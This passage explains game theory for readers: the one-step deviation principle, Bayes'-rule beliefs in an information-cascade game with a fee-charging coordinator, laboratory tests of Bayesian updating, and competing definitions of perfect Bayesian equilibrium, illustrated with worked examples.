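Her belief is about how play reached I, which her next choice can't change, so it is the same on both sides of the inequality. The inequality doesn't include the probability of reaching I, so a suboptimal choice at I violates it even if I is off path.

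She need not consider random alternatives, because randomising gives her an average of the payoffs from the actions she mixes, which cannot exceed the largest of them. For the same reason, she is willing to randomise only between equally good actions, as the recipient of the wrapped book was when b was 1/2.

### Checking one decision at a time

A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 strategies to compare. A *one-step deviation* changes her action at only one information set, so each strategy has only ten. Game theorists usually check only these, which is enough if her beliefs at later information sets are consistent with her earlier ones.

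An example shows what can go wrong when a player's beliefs change without new information. A prospector can walk away, which gives her 0, or buy a drilling licence. If she buys it and leaves it unused, she gets −1. If she drills, she gets 3 if there is oil and −3 if there isn't. At the start she thinks oil has probability 0.9. Her strategy is to walk away and, if she ever has a licence, to leave it unused. Suppose that at this second information set she thinks oil has probability only 0.1, although buying the licence has taught her nothing.

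No one-step deviation helps her. Once she has a licence, her belief is 0.1, so drilling is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.4, which is worse than the −1 she gets from not drilling. At the start, buying a licence that she will not use is worth −1, which is worse than the 0 she gets from not buying. But if she changed both decisions, the result would be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 under her initial belief. Her strategy therefore passes the one-step test but is not sequentially rational.

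Bayes' rule on the path of play doesn't exclude her strange second belief, because she never buys a licence and so never reaches the second information set. The test needs a condition that also applies off the path of play, which Watson calls *minimal consistency*. From each of a player's information sets to her next one, she keeps the same plan and updates her belief about everyone else, including chance, by conditional probability whenever their behaviour as she understood it could have led there, even if her own plan would not have. The prospector would have to keep her belief of 0.9, and the one-step test would then require her to drill.

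Watson proves that in finite games with minimal consistency, the one-step test and the full comparison always agree. Suppose a player's strategy passes the one-step test, but a strategy that changes it in several places does better. At the last information sets where the two differ, the original action is at least as good, so restoring it does not lower her payoff. Repeating this argument backwards through the game undoes every change without lowering her payoff, so the changed strategy cannot have been better. Her beliefs have to be consistent because she judges each restoration by her later belief, and that judgment must also be correct under her earlier one.

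The result predates Watson's version. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth showed in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* that a weak consistency condition on beliefs is enough for the principle to hold. Perea then found the weakest such condition in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002). If beliefs violate it, the one-step test gives the wrong answer for some payoffs. Manea uses the principle to prove that Selten's 1975 equilibrium is sequentially rational. Selten's definition treats each information set as if a separate player controlled it, so it directly rules out only one-step deviations.

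Games that never end pose a different problem, because the backward argument starts from the last change and there may not be one. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, give an example in which two players with identical payoffs take turns to stop or continue. If the game stops at move w, both get 1/w when w is even and −1/w when it is odd. If it never stops, both get 1. If the first player always continues and the second always stops, both get 1/2. If the second player continued just once, she would stop at move 4 and get 1/4. No single change helps either player, but if the second player never stopped, she would get 1.

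Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also show that this cannot happen if each player moves only finitely often, even when there are infinitely many players. Their theorem covers games in which everyone sees everything, but the same reasoning applies to the learning game. An agent makes at most two decisions: whether to join, and then what to report or how to act. Later agents' actions don't affect her payoff. So it is safe to check her decisions one at a time, provided she updates her beliefs properly when her signal arrives.

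### The fifth agent's visit, worked backwards

We can apply the test to one agent in the learning game. Signals are wrong with probability p = 0.3, and the first four agents have all joined and chosen +1. The coordinator uses Wei and Anastasopoulos's "no switch if indifferent" mechanism. As long as an agent without advice would follow her own signal, he recommends whatever she reports. Once a cascade would have begun without him, he follows the signal count, as in the earlier example with Ann, Bob and Carol, and repeats his last recommendation if the count is zero.

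The first two agents' recommendations therefore matched their reports, so everyone knows the count was 2 after them. The third and fourth agents would have received a recommendation of +1 whatever they reported, so the fifth agent cannot tell what they reported. Using Bayes' rule, she assigns probabilities of 0.152, 0.420 and 0.428 to the count now being 0, 2 or 4. If it is 0, her report will determine her recommendation; otherwise, she will receive a recommendation of +1 whatever she reports.

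**What to report.** Her last decision, if she joins, is what to tell the coordinator. Let β(w, m) be the probability that she assigned, before seeing her signal, to state w and earlier reports m. Let Q(y | w) be the probability of signal y in state w, which is 1 − p if they match and p if they don't. Let f(a | m, y′) be the probability that the coordinator recommends action a after earlier reports m and a report of y′ from her. Since she has to take the recommended action, she is right whenever it matches the state. If her signal is y and she reports y′, her expected payoff is

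U(y′ | y) = Σ β(w, m) Q(y | w) f(w | m, y′) / Σ β(w, m) Q(y | w) − fee,

where both sums run over all w and m. She is willing to report honestly if U(y | y) is at least U(−y | y). The fee and the denominator are the same whichever report she makes, so they drop out and leave the *truth-telling constraint*:

Σ β(w, m) Q(y | w) [f(w | m, y) − f(w | m, −y)] ≥ 0, for y = +1 and for y = −1.

For the fifth agent, a lie matters only if the count is 0. The earlier reports then cancel out, so the recommended action is right with probability 0.7 if she reports truthfully and 0.3 if she lies. If her signal is −1, she thinks a count of 0 has probability 0.21, and lying would lower her expected payoff by 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. If her signal is +1, that probability is 0.12 and lying would lower her expected payoff by 0.048. She tells the truth in both cases.

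The constraint rules out some mechanisms the coordinator might want to use. One is to keep recommending whatever each agent reports, so that the agent's action shows everyone her signal. Under this mechanism, a fifth agent with a signal of −1 would still think that +1 is the right action with probability 0.70. An honest report would commit her to −1, which is right with probability 0.30, so she would report +1 instead.

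The constraint holds only with equality for the third and fourth agents, so they are indifferent between reporting truthfully and lying, like Bob in the earlier example.

**How to act after staying out.** An agent who has not joined chooses the likelier state. If β(a) is the total probability that she assigned to state a before her signal, she picks a when

Q(y | a) β(a) ≥ Q(y | −a) β(−a).

Before seeing her signal, the fifth agent assigns probability 0.845 to state +1. If her signal is −1, the weight on state +1 is 0.3 × 0.845 = 0.253 and the weight on state −1 is 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.109, so she chooses +1. A signal of +1 makes state +1 even more likely, so she chooses +1 then too. She would therefore be in a cascade, and would be right with probability 0.845.

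In equilibrium every agent joins, so nobody ever makes the choice that follows staying out. That choice must still be optimal because it determines the value of joining. Suppose the fifth agent's strategy is to join, but to choose −1 if she stays out. Her choice after staying out would then be right with probability only 0.155. If we checked only her decision to join, we would conclude that she should be willing to pay up to 0.875 − 0.155 = 0.720 for advice that is right with probability 0.875. The one-step test rules out this strategy because it also applies at the information set she never reaches, where −1 is a bad choice.

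**Whether to join.** She makes this decision before she sees her signal, so she averages over both signals. Let g(w | y) be the probability that she would choose w if she stayed out and received signal y. The *participation constraint* is

Σ β(w, m) Q(y | w) [f(w | m, y) − g(w | y)] ≥ fee,

where the sum now runs over y as well as w and m. The left side is her chance of being right with the coordinator's recommendation minus her chance of being right alone. For the fifth agent it comes out as follows:

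| Signal count | Her probability | Right if she stays out | Right if she joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.428 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Average | | 0.845 | 0.875 |

The advice is worth about 0.030 to her. All of that value comes from the first row, where the coordinator knows, but she does not, that evidence no longer supports the cascade.

To work backwards in this way, the fifth agent must already know, when she decides whether to join, what she would believe after each signal. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, point out that the method generally requires a player to foresee her beliefs even at information sets she considers impossible. The fifth agent's task is easier because the only news she receives between her two decisions is her signal, and she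 knows that either signal could come.

### The highest fee

The fee appears in the participation constraint and nowhere else. Raising it makes no agent more likely to lie, so the coordinator raises it until the constraint holds with equality:

fee = Σ β(w, m) Q(y | w) [f(w | m, y) − g(w | y)].

Once the coordinator has chosen his recommendations, this formula fixes all his fees. If he wants an agent to take actions that are worse for her than her own choice, the fee is negative and he has to pay her to join. Wei and Anastasopoulos show that fees are never negative under the "no switch if indifferent" mechanism.

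For the fifth agent, the formula reduces to the probability that the count is 0 multiplied by the improvement in that case, ½ − p. Written out for any p, that is

fee = [2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)] × (½ − p).

With p = 0.3 the fee is 0.152 × 0.2 = 0.030, which is close to the maximum. With p = 0.1 it is only 0.008, because two accurate signals are rarely followed by two that contradict them. With p = 0.45 contradictions are common, but the fee is only 0.012 because following her own signal is hardly better than guessing.

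It also matters that she decides whether to join before seeing her signal. If the signal is +1, the advice is worth nothing to her because she would have chosen +1 anyway. If it is −1, which happens with probability 0.362, the advice is worth 0.084. The average value is again 0.030. If agents could see their signals before deciding, only those with a signal of −1 would pay to join.

### Indifference and empty threats

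A fifth agent who pays the full 0.030 is right with probability 0.875, so her expected payoff is 0.845, the same as if she stayed out. Joining and staying out are both best choices, so the equilibrium relies on her breaking the tie in the coordinator's favor.

At lower fees, sequential rationality requires the fifth agent to join, but Nash equilibrium does not. Consider only her fee, and suppose she plans to refuse anything above 0.010. The coordinator's best reply is to charge 0.010, which she accepts. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if he charged 0.020, she would get 0.855 by joining and 0.845 by refusing, so her plan to refuse is an empty threat, like the recipient's refusal of the wrapped book.

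As long as an unexpected fee doesn't change her beliefs about the count, a sequentially rational agent accepts any fee below the value of the advice and refuses any fee above it. At exactly that value, she can do either. But if she sometimes refused that fee, the coordinator would have no best fee, just as he had no best test in the two-state game when the agent refused if indifferent. Since the coordinator's choice must also be best for him, in equilibrium she accepts that fee with certainty.

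A lower fee would not break the third and fourth agents' ties, just as it would not break Bob's, so no similar argument shows that these two agents report truthfully. The fifth agent's fee of 0.030 therefore still depends on assuming that they do.

### The coordinator's own choice

Sequential rationality applies to the coordinator too. At his single information set, he must choose the f that maximises

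E[Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ × feeₜ],

where the expectation takes into account how agents would respond to that f. Wei and Anastasopoulos write this as a maximisation with four constraints. Agents must be willing to report truthfully, each fee must equal the value of the advice, agents who stay out must act optimally, and beliefs must be consistent with f and with the agents' strategies.

In principle the coordinator has to compare f with every other mechanism, including those that agents would refuse to join or in which they would lie, but in practice he can ignore those. If an agent would refuse to join, he could let her in free and recommend what she would have done alone. If she would lie, he could build the lie into his rule, so that an honest report gets her the same recommendation the lie would have.

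The "no switch if indifferent" mechanism satisfies every condition on the agents' side, but it does not maximise the coordinator's fees. In a game with only three agents it would earn him nothing, since the fifth agent is the first who could owe a fee. Under the earlier rule, which follows the count from the start, the third agent, Carol, pays 0.084. A rational coordinator facing three agents would therefore not announce "no switch if indifferent". The agents' responses to it form an equilibrium of the continuation game, but that is not enough for an equilibrium of the whole game. Wei and Anastasopoulos acknowledge that the mechanism isn't optimal for the coordinator, and propose it for a case in which someone else, such as a government, designs the rule and only needs to offer him a profit for running it.

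With infinitely many agents, f contains infinitely many recommendation rules, but discounting ensures that the coordinator cannot gain by changing all of them if he cannot gain by changing any single one. In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the one-step test to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Ray's short proof requires that two courses of play have nearly equal payoffs if they agree for long enough. The stopping game above violates this condition because two plays can agree for a million moves and still have payoffs that differ by about 1. A coordinator with δ = 0.9 satisfies it: even if every agent after the hundredth paid a fee of 1, those fees would add less than 0.0003 to his total. So if infinitely many changes improved his payoff, finitely many of them would too, and the backward argument works again.

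The coordinator's choice is also harder to check than an agent's, which requires only her beliefs and the strategies already in place, because it depends on how agents would respond to mechanisms he never announces. Those responses depend on what agents would believe after an unexpected announcement. If every such announcement led them to stay out, almost any profitable mechanism could be his best choice.

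## Second requirement: beliefs follow Bayes' rule on the path of play

The second requirement is that players form their beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the equilibrium strategies at every information set those strategies reach with positive probability. This requirement determines the fifth agent's belief that the signal count is 0 with probability 0.152, and her fee of 0.030 depends on that belief.

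### Beliefs as ratios

Let r(h, σ) be the probability that play reaches history h when everyone follows the strategies σ. Konicki and colleagues obtain this *reach probability* by multiplying together the probabilities of all the chance moves and choices that lead to h. Play reaches an information set I whenever it reaches one of the histories in I, so r(I, σ) is the sum of their reach probabilities. The requirement is then

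μ(h | I) = r(h, σ) / r(I, σ), whenever r(I, σ) > 0.

In the second version of the wrapped book, for example, "reference, offered" and "manual, offered" each have reach probability 1/4. The recipient's information set therefore has reach probability 1/2, and she assigns probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 to the book being the reference.

If a player remembers what she has done, her own earlier choices don't affect her belief. Their probabilities contribute the same factor to r(h, σ) for every history h in I, so they cancel in the ratio. But if her own plan never leads to I, like the prospector's plan to walk away, every term is zero and the ratio is undefined.

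### Updating after each action

In the learning game, the histories and the products get longer with every agent, so Wei and Anastasopoulos calculate beliefs recursively, updating the previous belief after each action.

The starting point is the prior. When the first agent arrives, she has seen only f, and each state has probability 1/2. Now suppose that the public record so far gives probability β(w, m) to state w and earlier reports m. The next agent joins and takes action a. The new probability of state w, earlier reports m and a report of y′ from her is

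β′(w, m, y′) = Σ_y β(w, m) Q(y | w) g(y′ | y) f(a | m, y′) / D,

where D is the sum of the numerator over every possible w, m and y′. The earlier belief β, the signal probability Q and the coordinator's rule f are the same as in the truth-telling constraint. Because she obeys, f(a | m, y′) is also the probability that she takes action a. The new factor, g(y′ | y), is the probability that she reports y′ when her signal is y. If she reports truthfully, it is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum remains. Her decision to join has no factor of its own, because she makes it before she sees her signal.

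Agents can calculate the last factor only if they know f. They can't see the reports, but they can work out what the coordinator would have recommended for each possible sequence of reports. Suppose the first two agents have both chosen +1. Under the "no switch if indifferent" mechanism, the second agent's action matched her report, so the count is 2 and the public belief in state +1 is 0.84. Under the earlier rule, which follows the count from the start, she would have received a recommendation of +1 whatever she reported, so her action adds no information and the public belief stays at 0.70. The public record is the same in both cases, so an agent who hadn't seen f would not know which belief to hold.

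When the next agent receives her own signal y, she makes one more revision in private:

β(w, m | y) = β(w, m) Q(y | w) / Σ β(w, m) Q(y | w),

where the sum runs over all w and m. Everyone else keeps the public belief until she acts.

### Why the signal count is enough

The formula assigns a probability to every possible sequence of reports, but the signal count n is enough to judge the state. As in the game without a coordinator, each truthful +1 multiplies the odds in favour of state +1 by (1 − p)/p and each −1 divides them by the same amount, so a signal count of n gives odds of ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ. Once the reports are known, the public record doesn't change these odds, because the coordinator never sees the state. The probability of each recommendation therefore depends only on the reports, and the f factors cancel. Statisticians call n a *sufficient statistic* for the state, because it contains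 all the information in the data about the state.

An agent who doesn't know the count can average over its possible values. If η(n) is the public probability of a count of n, then

P(W = +1) = Σₙ η(n) × ((1 − p)/p)ⁿ / [((1 − p)/p)ⁿ + 1].

This saves a lot of work, because nine reports can come in 512 different sequences but give only ten possible counts. An agent can also predict her recommendation from the count if f depends on the earlier reports only through the count, as it does under "no switch if indifferent".

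The shortcut depends on every signal being equally reliable and every report being truthful. If one agent's signal were wrong only 10 per cent of the time, a −1 from her would carry odds of 9 to 1. That would outweigh two ordinary +1 signals, whose combined odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, even though the count would still be positive. If the third and fourth agents reported +1 whatever their signals, the coordinator's tally could reach 4 with evidence from only two signals.

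### Four +1 actions in a row

We can derive the fifth agent's beliefs under "no switch if indifferent", with p = 0.3. Each new signal moves the count up or down by one. The count is more likely to rise when it is already high, because a high count makes state +1 more likely and +1 signals are more likely in that state. At a count of 1, for example, state +1 has probability 0.7, so the next signal is +1 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

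For the first action, the coordinator recommends whatever the first agent reports. Since f(+1 | −1) = 0, an agent who chooses +1 cannot have reported −1. The count is 1.

For the second action, the coordinator again recommends whatever the agent reports, so a second +1 raises the count to 2. The probability of state +1 is then 0.49/0.58 = 0.845.

**Third action.** Without the coordinator, a cascade would have begun by now, so the coordinator follows the count. The third report takes the count to 3 or 1, and he recommends +1 in both cases. The f factor is 1 for both reports, so nobody can tell from the action which report he received. The third signal is +1 with probability 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3 = 0.638, so the count is 3 with that probability and 1 with probability 0.362.

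**Fourth action.** The coordinator again recommends +1 whatever the agent reports. Even if the count falls from 1 to 0, he repeats his last recommendation. There are four ways for the count to move:

| Count before | Fourth signal | Probability | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 0.638 × 0.671 = 0.428 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.638 × 0.329 = 0.210 | 2 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.362 × 0.580 = 0.210 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.362 × 0.420 = 0.152 | 0 |

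Adding the two middle rows gives probabilities of 0.152, 0.420 and 0.428 for counts of 0, 2 and 4. For any p, they are

η(0) = 2p²(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²],
η(2) = [2p(1 − p)³ + 2p³(1 − p)] / [p² + (1 − p)²],
η(4) = [p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴] / [p² + (1 − p)²].

Wei and Anastasopoulos print these probabilities twice, and one version omits the factors of 2 from η(2). With p = 0.3, the probabilities in that version add up to only 0.79.

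The whole sequence of public beliefs is:

| Actions so far | Possible counts, with probabilities | Public belief in state +1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (1) | 0.500 |
| One +1 | 1 (1) | 0.700 |
| Two +1 | 2 (1) | 0.845 |
| Three +1 | 1 (0.362), 3 (0.638) | 0.845 |
| Four +1 | 0 (0.152), 2 (0.420), 4 (0.428) | 0.845 |

The public belief about the state stops changing after two actions, but the belief about the count keeps changing. The public knows that the coordinator has received two more reports but not their contents, so the range of possible counts widens.

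The fifth agent's own signal then changes her beliefs about both the state and the count. Her signal is independent of everyone else's given the state, but she doesn't know the state. A signal of −1 makes state −1 more likely, and so makes it more likely that the third and fourth agents also received −1. Her probability of a zero count rises to 0.152 × 0.5/0.362 = 0.21 after a signal of −1 and falls to 0.12 after a signal of +1.

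### A −1 action that reveals the count

Now suppose the fifth agent chooses −1. The coordinator recommends −1 only if the count is negative after the agent's report. Counts of 2 and 4 would still be positive, so the count must have been 0 and she must have reported −1. In the updating formula, the f factor is 0 for every other combination. The numerator and denominator are therefore both 0.152 × 0.5 = 0.076, so everyone knows that the count is now exactly −1.

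Everyone knows all five signals. The first two were +1, and the count could have returned to 0 only if the next two were −1. The public belief in state +1 drops from 0.845 to 0.30 after a single action.

If the fifth agent chooses +1 instead, only the combination of a zero count and a −1 report is impossible. The public belief in state +1 rises to 0.890, and the count is 1, 3 or 5 with probabilities 0.247, 0.435 and 0.318. Even an expected action is now informative, since it could have been different. The two possible beliefs average out to the belief that the public held before she acted:

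0.076 × 0.30 + 0.924 × 0.890 = 0.845.

Under Bayes' rule, an agent may expect to learn something from the next action, but she can't expect it to move her belief in a particular direction.

The −1 action benefits the sixth agent. With a count of −1, her own signal matters again, so the coordinator recommends whatever she reports and charges her nothing. She is right with probability 0.70, compared with 0.30 without a coordinator, because she would then still be in the +1 cascade. Wei and Anastasopoulos use this sequence of signals to prove that their mechanism strictly increases the agents' total welfare after fees.

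If the fifth agent chooses +1, the sixth can't break the run, because the count before her report is odd and at least 1. The seventh agent can break it, and so can every second agent after her. The first −1 puts the count at exactly −1, however long the run has lasted.

### Solving for beliefs and strategies together

The updating formula contains the agents' reporting strategy g, whose optimality depends on their beliefs. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2021) points out that probabilities in such games are usually well defined only once everyone's strategies are specified. It is therefore not possible in general to work out either the beliefs or the strategies first.

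An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of this circle, meaning that its strategies are among the best responses to the beliefs derived from them. In the second version of the wrapped book, if the giver always offers the reference, the strategies form an equilibrium only when he offers the manual one time in three and the recipient accepts half the time.

Without a coordinator, the learning game avoids this problem because no agent cares what later agents do. The first agent's best action depends only on her signal. Her strategy determines what the second agent should infer from her action, which determines his best action given his own signal, and so on. One can therefore solve for strategies and beliefs in the order agents arrive, without guessing either.

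The circularity returns with the coordinator because he does care about later agents. The best f for him depends on the fees, which depend on the agents' beliefs, which depend on f. For example, his rule for the third agent affects what the fifth will believe and therefore what she will pay. Wei and Anastasopoulos say this interdependence makes his problem "very complex". The same f can also have more than one fixed point, as in the example of Bob's reports and Carol's willingness to pay.

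### Where Bayes' rule gives no answer

The ratio becomes 0/0 at any information set that the strategies never reach. In the learning game, this happens as soon as somebody stays out. Tang and colleagues avoid this by conditioning only on events with positive probability. The third requirement covers beliefs after other events.

Bayes' rule gives an exact belief after any event with positive probability, however small. For example, the fifth agent chooses −1 after four +1 actions with probability only 0.076, but the rule still gives an exact belief when she does.

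### Do people update this way?

Economists have tested Bayesian updating in the cascade game without a coordinator. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, drew balls from one of two urns. Each subject privately saw a draw, heard the earlier predictions, and then publicly predicted which urn was in use, earning money if correct. When the early predictions agreed, it was rational for later subjects to make the same prediction whichever ball they had seen. Rational cascades formed in most of the periods in which they were possible.

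But a cascade is weak evidence of Bayesian updating, because simpler habits often lead to the same choices. In our example, the third agent's signal agrees with the first two +1 actions 64 per cent of the time. She then chooses +1 whether she applies Bayes' rule, copies the others or just follows her own signal. We can tell a Bayesian from someone who ignores her predecessors only in the other 36 per cent of cases.

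Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested experimentally whether Bayesian updating produced the cascades and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a larger experiment with 227 subjects. Fewer than 10 per cent did the full calculation correctly, which required inferring signals from earlier choices and combining all the information, including the signals' reliability and the prior.

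But people could make good choices without doing the calculation correctly. To test this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments. For each situation, defined by the earlier choices and the subject's own signal, he estimated from the data how often that signal was wrong. If it was wrong more than half the time, the subject should have gone against it. This is a fair test of the second requirement because it measures subjects against how their predecessors actually behaved, without assuming that those predecessors were rational.

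Weizsäcker found that when subjects should have gone against their own signals, most of them didn't. The average subject went against her signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas a Bayesian needs only better than even odds. According to the working-paper version, subjects in these situations earned 53 per cent of what they could have earned, hardly more than if they had chosen at random.

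*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) showed that these figures were too pessimistic. The experimenters had told their subjects the prior and the reliability of the signals, but Weizsäcker's method in effect estimated both from the data. Chance could therefore make a signal look more or less reliable than it was. In four treatments, the method even implied that the first player, who had nobody to follow, should go against her own signal.

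They also tested Weizsäcker's method on simulated players who sometimes made mistakes but had correct beliefs about other players' mistakes. In one simulation, when these players should have gone against their signals, they did so 88 per cent of the time, but the method estimated 61 per cent. The method could therefore suggest that players had biased beliefs when they did not.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true prior and signal reliabilities. They used 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, and about 95 per cent of their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

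| When subjects should go against their own signal | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share who do so | 44% | 60% |
| Probability of a wrong signal at which half do so | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.61 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1. Subjects earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have paid in these situations, and 93 per cent when they should have followed their own signals. The data still reject correct beliefs, and subjects still err towards their own signals, but these mistakes cost them much less than Weizsäcker thought.

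The two analyses also disagree about why people do better after a unanimous series of choices. In Weizsäcker's web appendix, later players who have seen such a series learn from it fairly quickly, while players who have seen mixed records are much less likely to go against their own signals when they should. Weizsäcker attributed this to unanimous records being easier to interpret. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues find that ease of interpretation no longer matters once they account for the payoffs correctly. People follow unanimous records more successfully because they have more to gain by doing so.

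Practice may reduce the bias further. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that the tendency to favour one's own signal nearly disappeared in another of their studies, which collected almost 20,000 observations from a single cascade experiment. They recommend experiments in which people make many decisions, which seems a better way to test an equilibrium concept than looking at a person's first few attempts. Even so, it is safer to use the second requirement to predict average choices and earnings than to describe what each person believes.

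The sharpest predictions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium are the most sensitive to departures from equilibrium play. In equilibrium without a coordinator, a third agent never chooses −1 after two +1 actions, so a cascade begins and observers stop learning. Suppose instead that the first two agents follow their signals, but a third agent with a signal of −1 chooses +1 only 60 per cent of the time. She receives that signal with probability 0.362, so she chooses −1 with probability 0.362 × 0.4 = 0.145. An observer who knows this can use Bayes' rule to learn from either action. A −1 reveals her signal and lowers the public belief in state +1 from 0.845 to 0.70, while a +1 raises it to 0.869 because she would sometimes have chosen −1 if her signal had been −1.

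These experiments had no coordinator. The coordinator's clients face a harder inference because they must work out what he is likely to have learned from reports they can't see. The fifth agent values advice at 0.2 times the probability that the count is 0. If she puts that probability at 0.10 instead of 0.152, she will pay at most 0.020, and a coordinator who charges the equilibrium fee of 0.030 will lose her as a client.

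## Third requirement: what counts as a plausible belief off the path

Players need beliefs even where Bayes' rule gives no answer, because those beliefs can determine what everyone does, even though players never expect to use them. A player keeps to her strategy because she expects to do worse by leaving it. How much worse depends on how others would react, which depends on what they would believe.

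There is still no agreed definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a situation Battigalli (2026) calls a "mess" in the lecture slides *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, and applied researchers often don't state which definition they use. Watson looked at ten articles from leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023, all about games in which one player informs the others or designs the rules. One article did not formally define its perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game.

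### A painting that may be a copy

Battigalli uses a three-player example in which one player has private information, a second acts without it, and a third acts after seeing both their actions. We can use the following game, which has the same structure, to compare the rival rules.

An owner has a painting that is either genuine or a copy, with equal probability, and he knows which. He can keep it or consign it to a dealer, who then either exhibits it for a fee or offers it to a collector. Neither the dealer nor the collector can tell whether it is genuine. The collector buys or passes. If he passes, the dealer keeps the painting to cover her costs.

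| Outcome | Owner | Dealer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the painting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dealer exhibits it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Collector buys, genuine | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Collector buys, copy | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Collector passes, genuine | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Collector passes, copy | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Let b be the collector's probability that the painting is genuine. Buying is worth 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 to him, so he buys if b is above 1/3. Let d be the dealer's probability. If she expects the collector to pass, offering the painting is worth 3d to her and exhibiting it is worth 2, so she offers it if d is above 2/3.

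In one equilibrium, the owner always consigns, the dealer always offers and the collector always buys. By Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1/2, so the collector expects to gain 1/2. Two other assessments meet the first two requirements, but each depends on what players would believe after an unexpected move.

The owner always consigns and the dealer always exhibits. If the dealer did offer the painting, the collector would be certain it was a copy (b = 0) and would pass. The dealer's own belief is 1/2, so she expects only 1.5 from an offer and is right to exhibit. If the collector's belief stayed at 1/2, he would buy, and the dealer would do better to make the offer.

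**The surprise consignment.** The owner always keeps the painting. If he consigned it, the dealer would be certain it was genuine (d = 1) and offer it, but the collector would be certain it was a copy (b = 0) and pass, so the owner would lose 1. He keeps it only because the dealer and the collector would draw opposite conclusions from the consignment. If they shared a belief below 1/3, the dealer would exhibit the painting and the owner would get 1. If their shared belief were above 1/3, the collector would buy it and the owner would get 3. At exactly 1/3 the owner would get at least 1, so he would consign the painting under any shared belief.

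### No restriction at all

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows both assessments. It requires only that each off-path choice be optimal under some belief. No belief could justify the recipient's refusal in the first version of the wrapped-book game, so it excludes that refusal. It applies to every kind of game considered here, and nobody has to check where the off-path beliefs came from.

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium restricts off-path beliefs so little that it need not even be subgame perfect, as Bonanno (2010) points out in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*. Suppose one player can either stop the game or let two others choose simultaneously. The game tree has to show one of those two moving first and the other moving without seeing that choice. If the first player stops the game, the later mover's information set is off path, so she may believe that the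 earlier mover deviated from his strategy. Her strategy then need not be a best reply to his, even though their moves form a subgame.

### Nobody signals what they don't know

Fudenberg and Tirole's 1991 conditions exclude both assessments in the painting game. They apply to finite *multistage games with observed actions and independent types*. In these games, each player may receive private information at the start, called her *type*, and one player's type carries no information about another's. Play then proceeds in stages, and after each stage everyone sees all the actions taken in it.

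As Watson restates them, the conditions govern how people revise their beliefs from one stage to the next:

1. The new belief about a player's type depends on the earlier history and on that player's own latest action, and on nobody else's latest action.
2. The revision follows Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies to that player's action.
3. Beliefs about different players' types remain independent of each other.

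Game theorists call the idea behind the first condition "no signalling what you don't know". The dealer doesn't know whether the painting is genuine, so the collector can't learn anything about that from her surprise offer. His belief stays at 1/2 and he buys, which rules out the equilibrium in which she always exhibits.

The surprise consignment is different, because the owner does know whether the work is genuine. Fudenberg and Tirole let observers draw any conclusion from it, from "certainly genuine" to "certainly a copy". But they assume that everyone who observes a player holds the same belief about his type. The dealer and the collector must therefore agree after the consignment, and the dealer's offer gives the collector no reason to change his mind.

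These conditions are easy to check, since one can take one player and one stage at a time, but they cover few games. They do not cover the learning game, because its reports and recommendations are private, and Watson notes that they do not cover his two-state game either.

### Updating each part separately

Watson proposes *plain consistency* to extend the same idea to other games. He describes a player's belief as a probability distribution over everybody's strategies, including chance. Suppose that she regards one part of this, L, as independent of the rest, and that reaching her next information set tells her two separate things: L is in some set E, and the rest is in some set F. If E had positive probability, she must update her belief about L by the usual formula,

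p′(X) = p(X and E) / p(E), for any set X of possibilities for L,

even if F had probability zero. A surprise about one part is no excuse for abandoning Bayes' rule on the other.

For the collector facing a surprise offer, let L consist of the painting's authenticity and the owner's strategy. He learns that the owner consigned, which had probability 1, and that the dealer made an offer, which had probability 0. The formula applies to L and leaves his belief at 1/2, so plain consistency excludes the surprise offer.

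Watson also has an example in which the formula gives unequal odds. Player 1 is certain to choose a, while player 2 chooses c, d and e with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 moves only if player 1 has chosen b and player 2 has chosen d or e. Player 1's choice of b had probability zero, but it is independent of player 2's choice, so player 3 should assign d a probability of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and e a probability of 3/4. Several other published definitions would allow player 3 to hold any belief about d and e.

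However, plain consistency still allows the dealer and the collector to interpret the surprise consignment differently. It governs only how a single player's belief changes between two of her own information sets, and the formula doesn't apply here because the consignment had probability zero for both players. Even one player's beliefs after a surprise can depend on how she reached it.

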